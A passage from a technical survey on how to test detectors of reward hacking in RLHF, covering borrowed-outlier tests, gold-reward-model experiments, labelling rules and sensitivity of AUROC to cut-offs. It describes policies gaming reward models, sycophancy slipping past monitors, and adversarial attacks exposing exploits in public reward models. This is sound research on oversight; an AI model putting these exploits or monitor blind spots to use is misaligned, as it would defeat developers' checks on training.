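So unfamiliar responses do cause reward errors, and unfamiliar prompts cause few. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. The detector, meanwhile, was weakest on light scrambling. This is an awkward combination for anyone monitoring a policy, because a policy drifts gradually and passes through the mildly unfamiliar region first. (LeVine and colleagues don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real shift, and they doubt that the human labels still hold for heavily scrambled text.)

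Their detector adapts the energy score, a standard tool for classifiers. For a pair of responses with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$ it is

$$-\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

and a higher value means less familiar. Even on this test it is a weak detector: catching 95% of the pairs with translated summaries means also flagging 71% of the untouched pairs. For exploits the formula is worse than weak. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a score of −1.3, and rewards of 5 and 4 give −5.3, so the detector treats highly rewarded text as the most familiar. It can spot French summaries because they tend to get low rewards. An exploit gets a high reward by definition, and so this detector would rank it among the safest responses. An AUROC of 0.73 on translations gives no hint of that.

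Other researchers have made their own outliers for reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes adding notes to the responses in a preference pair, such as a tag calling the better response low quality. The paper also warns that a detector calibrated and tested on the same kind of alteration might learn only the wording of the notes. When the notes used a new vocabulary, detection from the reward model's raw features stayed close to chance. Detection from sparse autoencoder features, which re-express the activations as a small number of active concepts, remained much better. Tests on borrowed outliers rarely include such a check.

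The policy's own text can also contain unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) collects the responses generated during reinforcement learning and separates out those with at least one token to which a reference policy gives zero probability. On comparisons involving these responses, the proxy reward model's accuracy fell to 58.1%. This figure isn't comparable with LeVine and colleagues' 65.7%, which comes from a different reward model. Measuring accuracy this way also requires new judgements of which response was better, which translation avoids.

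### Scores checked against quality

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether a detector's score is related to the quality of a text, which none of the tests above measures. They scored text that a model had generated itself. They trained one model to summarise BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other news publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. A second model translated English into French.

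The main score is a relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of an output's embedding from the training outputs minus its distance from the model's outputs on a broad sample of web text. The subtraction removes strangeness common to text in general. The score is compared with perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability.

The relative distance detected foreign datasets almost perfectly for summaries, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 on chat dialogues but only 0.42 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so it ranked those articles as slightly more familiar than the BBC articles.

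Ren and colleagues then had three people rate each of 100 summaries from four of the datasets. They compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Correlation with human ratings | BBC summaries only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |

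Signs are set so that a positive value means the score tends to agree with the quality ratings. Ignoring ties, 0.053 means that the distance ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, and 0.385 means about 69%. Much of the difference comes from pooling the datasets. The average rating was 0.70 out of 1 for BBC summaries and 0.38 for chat dialogues, so a score that identifies the dataset will correlate with quality even if it can't rank two summaries from the same dataset.

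That explanation is incomplete, because distance also had a correlation of 0.31 within the chat dialogues, compared with 0.07 for perplexity. Distance may therefore become informative once text is far enough from the reference. The translation results are less encouraging. Within passages from the Koran, the set the model translated worst, distance had a slightly negative correlation with an automatic quality score.

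Labelling texts as outliers because they come from another dataset can be misleading, as the legal texts show. With these texts labelled as outliers, the relative distance for their translations gave an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance. But the model translated them better than any other set, including held-out text from its own training distribution, and they shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. If the purpose was to predict translation quality, the detector was right to score them as familiar.

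Ren and colleagues use their scores for what they call selective generation, where the system withholds an output if its predicted quality is low. They rank all outputs by perplexity and again by distance, convert both ranks to percentiles and add them. An output at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for distance gets 110, and the system withholds the outputs with the highest totals first. To evaluate this, they plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. The combined score did better than either component at almost every share.

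The combined score ranks some plainly bad text among the worst outputs, such as several summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that consisted entirely of "All images are copyrighted". But much of the benefit comes from dropping whole datasets, starting with Reddit stories and chat dialogues. A developer who monitors one policy on its usual prompts has no such datasets to drop, so the 0.053 may be more relevant to that use.

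### A translated answer and a padded one

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A good answer is six minutes, then cold water. A second answer gives the same advice in French. A third is 300 words of fluent English that praises the question, lists considerations about egg size, gives the six-minute time twice and ends by offering to help with other breakfast dishes.

A borrowed-outlier test labels a correct answer in French an outlier. Almost any language detector will catch it, but the reward model may well underrate it. A padded answer from the policy doesn't come from another dataset, and every sentence in it would look normal in the reference set. The policy produces it because training favoured answers like it, and it scores highly if the reward model rewards length. Since the borrowed answers weren't selected for their reward, the test can show that a detector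 responds to a change of language, source or topic, but not that it responds to text selected for high reward.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They train a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on a restricted set of failures. Then they add a novelty score to its output and test the sum on seven kinds of failure excluded from the training set. One is extreme sycophancy, where the prompts are familiar but the responses flatter the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. They also test it on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They always set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

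| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged | Extreme sycophancy caught | Average over seven failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% | 49.9% | 38.8% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% | 58.6% | 43.1% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 53.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance made the monitor flag nearly all the harmless translations, but it caught only 4 percentage points more of the sycophancy. Feng and colleagues looked at the activations of one guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The sycophantic responses fell along the same line, so their distance from familiar text was small. (The sycophantic responses are still examples of a chosen failure, not the product of optimising against a reward model.)

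They also found that adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set removed most of the false alarms, cutting the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss in average recall. This works well for a deployed monitor when someone can confirm that a new kind of text is harmless. During policy training, though, deciding which new text is harmless brings back the original labelling problem.

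### Using borrowed outliers to rule detectors out

A defender of these tests can grant all this and still argue that the tests are useful for ruling out bad detectors, since there is little reason to trust a detector with subtler changes if it can't even detect a change of language.

This argument fails because a detector can catch exploits without being able to detect foreign text. InfoRM's encoder is meant to discard whatever doesn't affect labellers' preferences. If it gave a French answer and its English original the same code, the detector would fail a translation test while working as intended. Perplexity scored 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so it would have done badly if Ren and colleagues had used that test to eliminate detectors, but it predicted the quality of BBC summaries much better than the distance did. In Feng and colleagues' results, perplexity also responded far less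 to Swahili than the Mahalanobis distance did, but helped more with sycophancy.

The outcome also depends on which outliers one borrows. Ganguly and colleagues adapted several older detectors to sentence embeddings as baselines. Two of these were AdaScale, which had an AUROC of 0.11 on a hate-speech collection and 0.70 on policy violations involving code, and FDBD, which had 0.77 and 0.29. Someone who tested only on the hate-speech collection would keep FDBD and eliminate AdaScale, and someone who tested only on the code violations would do the reverse.

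LeVine and colleagues showed that their reward model was almost 7 points less accurate on translated summaries, so a detector that misses those summaries misses a real source of reward errors. This failure counts against the detector if the policy is likely to write in other languages, but much less if the policy writes only English. A very low AUROC is still a good reason to check for a reversed sign, a badly estimated covariance matrix or an unsuitable layer before spending money on better labels.

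## Controlled experiments with a gold reward model

An experimenter can label a policy's own responses cheaply by using a gold reward model instead of human labellers. This model defines which responses are good within the experiment, and the experimenter can run it on everything the policy writes.

### The setup

Gao and colleagues built their experiment on the data and models of InstructGPT. Their gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings. To make each synthetic comparison, they sampled two responses to a prompt from the policy and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

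They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, with best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and used the gold model only to measure the result. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on validation pairs.

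This design lets the experimenter choose how exploitable the proxy is. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

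### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling they fit

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$ the condition is $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (The caption to their plot of maximum gold scores gives $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the condition is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$. This puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$.

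With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and an $n$ of about 1,400. With further optimisation, the gold reward would fall back to its starting level at twice the peak distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times its own peak distance.

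Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ and report that the formula predicted the new results accurately. This was a real advance prediction, but it extrapolated less far than the 60-fold increase in $n$ implies, because $d$ rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

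Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between that slope and $\alpha$ to selection for noise in the proxy, and they attribute $\beta$ mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If they are right, even a perfect novelty detector could address only the losses in the $\beta$ term.

### Why KL divergence is a poor measure of optimisation

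KL divergence is a kind of novelty score, but for a whole policy. The curves use it as their only input, so a developer can use it to estimate how much exploitation to expect, but only within one method of optimisation.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same change in reward. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning starts each update from the previous policy, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Coste and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with open models, reached a divergence of about 8.4 with $n = 12{,}500$, while their PPO runs often went far beyond that and sometimes exceeded 150. (They estimate the divergence differently for PPO, so the two scales don't match exactly.)

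A more basic reason is that a policy can change in ways that neither reward model responds to, such as using a different greeting, and every such change adds to the divergence. A small, targeted change can alter the reward a lot while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but its gold reward was no higher. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the SFT model but differ in how much their proxy rewards overstate their quality.

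Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another measure of how far optimisation has gone. The gold scores of the two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy and gold early on and later peaks at a higher gold score.

### From scores to labels

All of these curves are averages over many prompts, but testing a detector requires a label for each response. The gold model scores every response, so the remaining step is to define a rule that turns each response's proxy and gold scores into a label.

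A riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiments illustrates the difficulty. Given the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected the following answers as $n$ increased.

| Answer | First selected at $n$ | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rambling text about clams | 1 | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| A pipe that won't stay full | 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
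| A sponge | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| Something for stirring liquid | 30 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.81 |
| A tornado | 100 | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| A bore hole | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| A pothole | 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule labels a response an exploit if its gold score is below some cut-off. A cut-off of 0 marks the clams, the pipe, the stirring answer and the tornado. But the clams are not an exploit, because their proxy score is also low. The rule needs a second condition on the proxy score, and even then the cut-off is arbitrary because rewards have no natural zero. Prompts also differ in difficulty, so each response should be compared with SFT responses to the same prompt. This requires many SFT responses. With ten per prompt, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%, so a response that is actually 1.96 standard deviations below average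 could easily be measured as 1.6 or 2.6 below.

The gap between proxy and gold score is a more direct measure of reward error. Labelling every response with a gap above 0.5 picks out the stirring answer, the tornado and the bore hole. The bore hole has an above-average gold score, so it is overrated but not necessarily bad. Computing the gap requires both reward models to be on the same scale, which is why Gao and colleagues' rescaling matters.

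A less obvious flaw of the gap rule is that the proxy score alone predicts the label. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule labels every response whose gap exceeds 2. A "detector" that returns the proxy score then has an AUROC of about 0.92, although it does not measure novelty. Any detector whose score rises with reward would look good for the same reason, so a test with this rule should report the proxy score as a baseline.

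Rank reversal avoids the problem of scale. It compares two responses to the same prompt and counts an error if the proxy ranks one higher and the gold model ranks it lower. The result depends on which response is used for comparison. The stirring answer, the tornado and the bore hole are all reversals when compared with the sponge, but only the first two are when compared with the pipe, and none are when compared with the clams. Two nearly identical responses can also swap places because of tiny differences in score.

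No rule of this kind can correct the gold model's own mistakes. For the riddle, the gold model scored "pothole" higher than "sponge", the usual answer.

### A strict rule and its cut-off

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use two of these rules to judge attacks on a reward model. Their standard criterion is rank reversal. Because similar responses can meet it by chance, they add a strict criterion for experiments with a gold model:

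$$z_{\text{proxy}} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z_{\text{gold}} < -1.96$$

Here $z$ is a score in standard deviations above the mean for SFT responses. The proxy must score the response above average, and the gold model must score it exceptionally low. This is close to the definition of an exploit, and it excludes both the clams and the bore hole. It would exclude all seven answers to the riddle if their gold scores are read as standard deviations, since the lowest is −0.52.

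Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as the bottom 5% of SFT scores. In a normal distribution, only 2.5% of values lie below −1.96, and the cut-off for the bottom 5% is −1.645. The 5% usually associated with 1.96 also includes the 2.5% of values above +1.96.

The difference can greatly affect a detector's measured performance. In an invented example, ten responses to one prompt all have above-average proxy scores. A and B are garbled; C, D and E are padded; and the other five are acceptable. Two detectors rank the responses by novelty, with 10 as the most novel.

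| Response | Proxy $z$ | Gold $z$ | Rank by detector 1 | Rank by detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −2.6 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | −2.1 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | −1.8 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 1.4 | −1.7 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1 | 8 |
| F | 0.5 | −0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| G | 1.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| H | 2.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| I | 3.0 | 0.8 | 9 | 2 |
| J | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4 | 1 |

With the cut-off at −1.96, only A and B are exploits. This gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an exploit and a non-exploit. Detector 1 orders all of them correctly except B against I, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Moving the cut-off to −1.645 makes C and D exploits too, and detector 1 then orders only 13 of the 24 pairs correctly.

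| Labelling rule | Exploits | AUROC, detector 1 | AUROC, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold $z$ below −1.96 | A, B | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gold $z$ below −1.645 | A–D | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Gold $z$ below −1 | A–E | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Gap above 2 | A–E, H, I | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Changing only the cut-off takes detector 1 from excellent to worse than chance. Moving it from the bottom 2.5% to the bottom 5% also reverses the ranking of the two detectors. This happens because detector 1 finds garbled text but misses padding, and whether padded responses count as bad depends on the cut-off. Using only ten responses exaggerates the effect, but a larger sample would not remove it, because the kinds of bad response near the cut-off could still differ from those far below it. A test should therefore report the AUROC at several cut-offs.

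### Attacks that meet the strict rule

A strict criterion leaves few exploits to test with. If proxy and gold scores for ordinary SFT responses are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, only about 3 responses in 10,000 will meet it. Optimisation raises the share, but perhaps not by enough. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy for three times as many steps as gave the best performance. On 128 test prompts, only 1.3% of this policy's responses (about two) met the strict criterion. They found that many of the responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

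Their own method, Adv-RM, produces exploits on purpose. It trains a separate policy to find responses on which two reward models disagree. In the synthetic experiment, both models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learn from the same gold-labelled comparisons, presented in a different order. If the target model's score $R_1$ is above the SFT average for the prompt, the adversarial policy receives

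$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is around 10. Below the average it receives a much lower reward. The policy thus learns to keep the target's score acceptable while pushing the second model's score down as far as it can. A filter afterwards keeps responses with a disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above the SFT average.

| Source of responses | Rank reversal | Strict criterion |
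|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Overoptimised policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are for the test prompts. Adv-RM's rates count only the most disputed of four attempts at each prompt, and its strict success rate on the training prompts was 93%. The synonym results support the worry about rank reversal, since nearly a fifth of these attacks reversed a ranking but none produced a response that was bad by the strict criterion.

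Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were among the top performers on RewardBench, a public benchmark. Here they had no gold model and used rank reversal with human annotators as judges. The attack succeeded against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in 100% of cases, against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward in 83% and against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in 79%. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron still gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 rewarded answers without punctuation. Llama-3.1-Nemotron is also the gold model in the synthetic experiment.

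Adversarial responses would give a detector test plenty of exploits, but they favour some detectors over others. Adv-RM selects responses on which reward models disagree, so a detector based on ensemble disagreement should find them almost by construction. The method misses any exploit that fools both models, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. It also trains its policy to find exploits, whereas an ordinary policy may drift towards milder faults such as padding.

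In the same study, Bukharin and colleagues came close to testing a detector on individual responses when they compared the disagreement between their two reward models with each response's gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for responses from the SFT model, where disagreement barely predicted quality, and −0.70 for Adv-RM's responses. They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high and mostly noise when it is low, so penalising it throughout training might do harm.

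The −0.70 correlation also has a simpler explanation. The target model gives all of Adv-RM's responses acceptable scores, so when the two models disagree strongly, the second has usually given a low score. The correlation may therefore mainly show that a second reward model can identify responses that the first scores too highly. That is useful, but a developer could get the same benefit directly from the second model's score. Neither correlation covers responses from an ordinary policy in the middle of training, which a detector would have to handle.

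### Ensemble variance as a penalty and as a signal

Coste and colleagues studied ordinary policies, using the variance of a five-member ensemble. Their gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a collection of tools for simulating human feedback. The policy is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies have 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Human labellers often disagree, so in some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the gold model's labels before training the proxies.

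They mainly tested the variance by subtracting it from the reward. With best-of-$n$ and noisy labels, a policy that maximised the average of the five rewards still overoptimised. Subtracting the variance or using the lowest of the five rewards prevented this. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy ended up with a noticeably lower gold reward.

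These results don't show conclusively that variance identifies exploits, because a penalty can also work just by holding the policy back. Gao and colleagues interpret their KL penalty this way, since its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. The comparison with a single reward model suggests that the variance penalty does more, because it prevented overoptimisation with a much smaller loss of performance. But part of the benefit comes from having five reward models. Without label noise, all three ensemble methods raised the final gold reward of best-of-$n$ by up to about 30%, including the plain average, which ignores variance.

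Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance during PPO. When the policy maximised the average reward, the variance nearly tripled without label noise and rose to about 2.5 times its initial level with noise. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. The variance therefore increased during optimisation, as a warning signal should. It also started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble could be useless for another.

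They did not compare variance with gold scores for individual responses. But their best-of-$n$ experiment generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the proxy and the gold model, using about 700 GPU hours. Those 12.5 million responses would have been enough to test a detector at any of the cut-offs above.

### Lightweight uncertainty and the gap

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, came closer. They wanted an uncertainty score that needs only one reward model. For a response with last hidden vector $e$, the score measures how well the preference data determine the weights of the reward model's linear layer in the direction of $e$:

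$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum covers both responses in every training pair, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 400 and 25, and $b = 1$, a response with the vector (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1 and one with (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 0.4. The second is higher because the training data vary less in that direction.

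This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, with the preference data as the reference set and without subtracting the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward error is at most $U$ plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network. A large $U$, like a large distance, allows a large error but does not imply one. Differences in topic between prompts can also make $U$ misleading, as they can the distance, because the matrix uses single responses rather than the differences within pairs.

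To test the score, Zhang and colleagues trained a gold reward model from LLaMA-13B, and a proxy reward model and a policy from LLaMA-7B, once for dialogue and once for summaries. Every 10 steps of PPO, they saved some responses and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and the uncertainty. Uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and using five such models didn't help. The ensemble was especially poor for summaries, where its variance did not rise steadily with the gap.

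This is direct evidence, from a policy's own responses, that a score computed in latent space can follow reward error. It can't show whether the score separates good from bad responses at any one time. Both uncertainty and the gap grow during training, so they will be correlated across a whole run even if they are unrelated within each checkpoint. Suppose early responses all have gaps near 0 and uncertainties near 1, and late responses have gaps near 2 and uncertainties near 3. A plot of all the responses slopes upwards, but the AUROC at either checkpoint could still be 0.5. The same thing happened when Ren and colleagues pooled their summaries from several datasets. The main text by Zhang and colleagues presents the relationship as plots, without a correlation coefficient or an AUROC for single checkpoints.

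A signal that follows the average gap is enough for deciding when to stop a training run, but filtering individual responses requires the stronger result. Zhang and colleagues also used the uncertainty as a penalty on each response, in experiments with real human preferences. The resulting policy beat one trained with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble on 64% of summaries and lost on 26%, according to a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements. But the two policies also learned from different reward models, so the better penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

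### InfoRM's simulation

InfoRM, a 2024 paper by Miao and colleagues, also includes a suitable experiment. They trained a gold model from Vicuna-7B and used it to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels. They trained proxies of several sizes, with and without the information bottleneck, then optimised the policy against each one with PPO.

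With an ordinary proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and label noise made this worse. With InfoRM, both kept rising. A KL penalty helped the ordinary proxy up to a strength of 0.001, but stronger penalties lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM did better at every penalty strength. Its gold reward also held up better when the prompts for reinforcement learning came from a different dataset.

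These results are about InfoRM as a reward model. Miao and colleagues did not compare its outlier index with gold scores for individual responses or whole checkpoints. They tested the index only in separate experiments with real preference data, where there was no gold model and GPT-4 labelled which responses were overoptimised. The simulation doesn't support the claim that the index detects overoptimisation, because a proxy can resist exploitation even if its latent space isn't useful for detecting exploits.

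The comparison would have needed no further training, because the simulated policies had already generated responses, the gold model could score them, and InfoRM's encoder could turn them into codes. The Cluster Separation Index applies only to batches, but the distance from each code to the nearest SFT code would have given a score for each response. In the main simulation, the data for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all came from AlpacaFarm, so the test would still have been fairly easy. In practice these stages often use different datasets, and a detector then has to avoid flagging harmless differences between them.

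## How far a gold reward model can stand in for human judgement

Every label in a gold-model experiment depends on the assumption that people would find a response bad if the gold model gives it a low score. This is reasonable for text similar to the preference comparisons the gold model was trained on. But a detector test relies on the same assumption for responses a policy writes after heavy optimisation, which may look quite different from that training text.

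### Gold scores on unfamiliar text

Like the proxy, a gold model is trained on a limited set of comparisons. As the policy drifts, its text can become unfamiliar to both models, so the gold labels may be least reliable on the responses that a novelty detector should flag.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree about policy-generated text. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining data. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The accuracies of the 25 models on held-out human comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, both for Reddit summaries and for assistant replies, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer any one of them as a gold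 model.

The choice of gold reward model matters on optimised text. Two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) gave the same summary out of 64 the highest score 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% if they didn't. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several of the 64 may be about equally good. But the models' rankings of a policy's summaries also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The labels in a detector test may therefore depend on the gold model's random seed, and more so at later checkpoints.

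Gold models also have exploits. Bukharin and colleagues successfully attacked the model they used as the gold model in their synthetic experiment. An ordinary policy doesn't optimise against the gold model, so it isn't especially likely to find these exploits unless the proxy has them too.

Unreliable gold labels also make published accuracies hard to interpret. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* flags responses that contain extremely improbable tokens and reports lower proxy accuracy on them. Across three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons for unflagged responses and 58–62% for flagged ones. The paper treats the gold model as the truth and calls these figures accuracies. If the gold model were perfect, 58% would mean that the proxy was only slightly better than guessing. But two models that were each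 right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would also agree on 58% of comparisons.

Response length may also explain part of the difference, because the detector flags any response with at least one improbable token. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being improbable, the detector flags 18% of 100-token responses and 63% of 500-token responses. In the paper's experiments, ordinary PPO pushed responses towards the maximum length.

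### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

If the gold model's errors were unrelated to the proxy's, optimising against the proxy would not make gold scores systematically too high. The problem is that the two sets of errors may be correlated. Write $e_P$ and $e_G$ for the amounts by which the proxy and the gold model overrate a response compared with human judgement. If both errors are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_G$ and correlation $\rho$, the average gap between proxy and gold score for responses with proxy error $e_P$ is

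$$e_P\left(1 - \rho\,\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_P}\right)$$

Suppose the proxy overrates a response by 2 points, and the correlation between the proxy's errors and the gold model's is 0.5. If the two models' errors are typically the same size, the gold model overrates the response by 1 point on average, so the experiment reveals only half of the proxy's error. If the gold model's errors are typically half as large as the proxy's, the experiment reveals three quarters of it. A better gold model therefore helps even when its errors are correlated with the proxy's.

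The best-of-$n$ results of Eisenstein and colleagues give an idea of how strong the correlation can be. One reward model selects the response it scores highest out of $n$, and another model scores the same response. The first score minus the second is the first model's overestimate, as measured by the second model.

| Task and model size | Overestimate revealed by a model with the same pretraining | Overestimate revealed by a model with different pretraining |
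|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With $n = 64$ for summaries and $n = 32$ for dialogue, a model that shares its pretraining with the selecting model reveals only 27% to 59% of the overestimate that a model with a different pretraining seed reveals. Even the overestimate measured with a different seed is probably too low, because all the models share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of human comparisons. Bai and colleagues had earlier trained a policy with one reward model and measured it with another, fitted to separate comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this may have understated reward hacking, because both reward models had the same pretraining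 data.

The two scorers in gold-model experiments often come from one family. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA models, and Bukharin and colleagues used Llama 3.1. Models of different sizes have different starting weights, so these pairs are more like the right-hand column of the table than the left. Coste and colleagues used different families, with a LLaMA-based gold model and Pythia proxies, but the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels.

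Eisenstein and colleagues also tested something close to the one-family case. They judged their policies with a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. On dialogue, T5-XXL agreed with 71.5% of held-out human labels, hardly more than the largest proxies' 69.2%. On summaries, the figures were 79.5% and 71.4%. They then used PaLM-2, a general language model that had not trained on these comparisons, to pick the better of two responses. Its judgements showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates that fell as the policies moved away from the SFT model. PaLM-2 can't replace human judges either, but its errors are less likely to match the proxies'.

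Shared errors affect where gold reward appears to peak. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where $\beta$ governs the decline. If shared errors made the measured $\beta$ a third too low, gold reward would peak at a $d$ 50% larger than human ratings would, and a developer who stopped training at the gold peak would stop too late.

Some exploits may escape every scorer in a family. Eisenstein and colleagues examined policies trained against ensembles with five different pretraining seeds and found several changes that all five members rewarded:

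- In dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data had that format.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

They explain this by saying that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far away, where all members can be wrong in the same direction. They identified these changes by comparing outputs with the training data, without human ratings, so some may be benign novelty. Lists in particular might be an improvement, since crowdworkers in another experiment preferred answers with lists 69% of the time.

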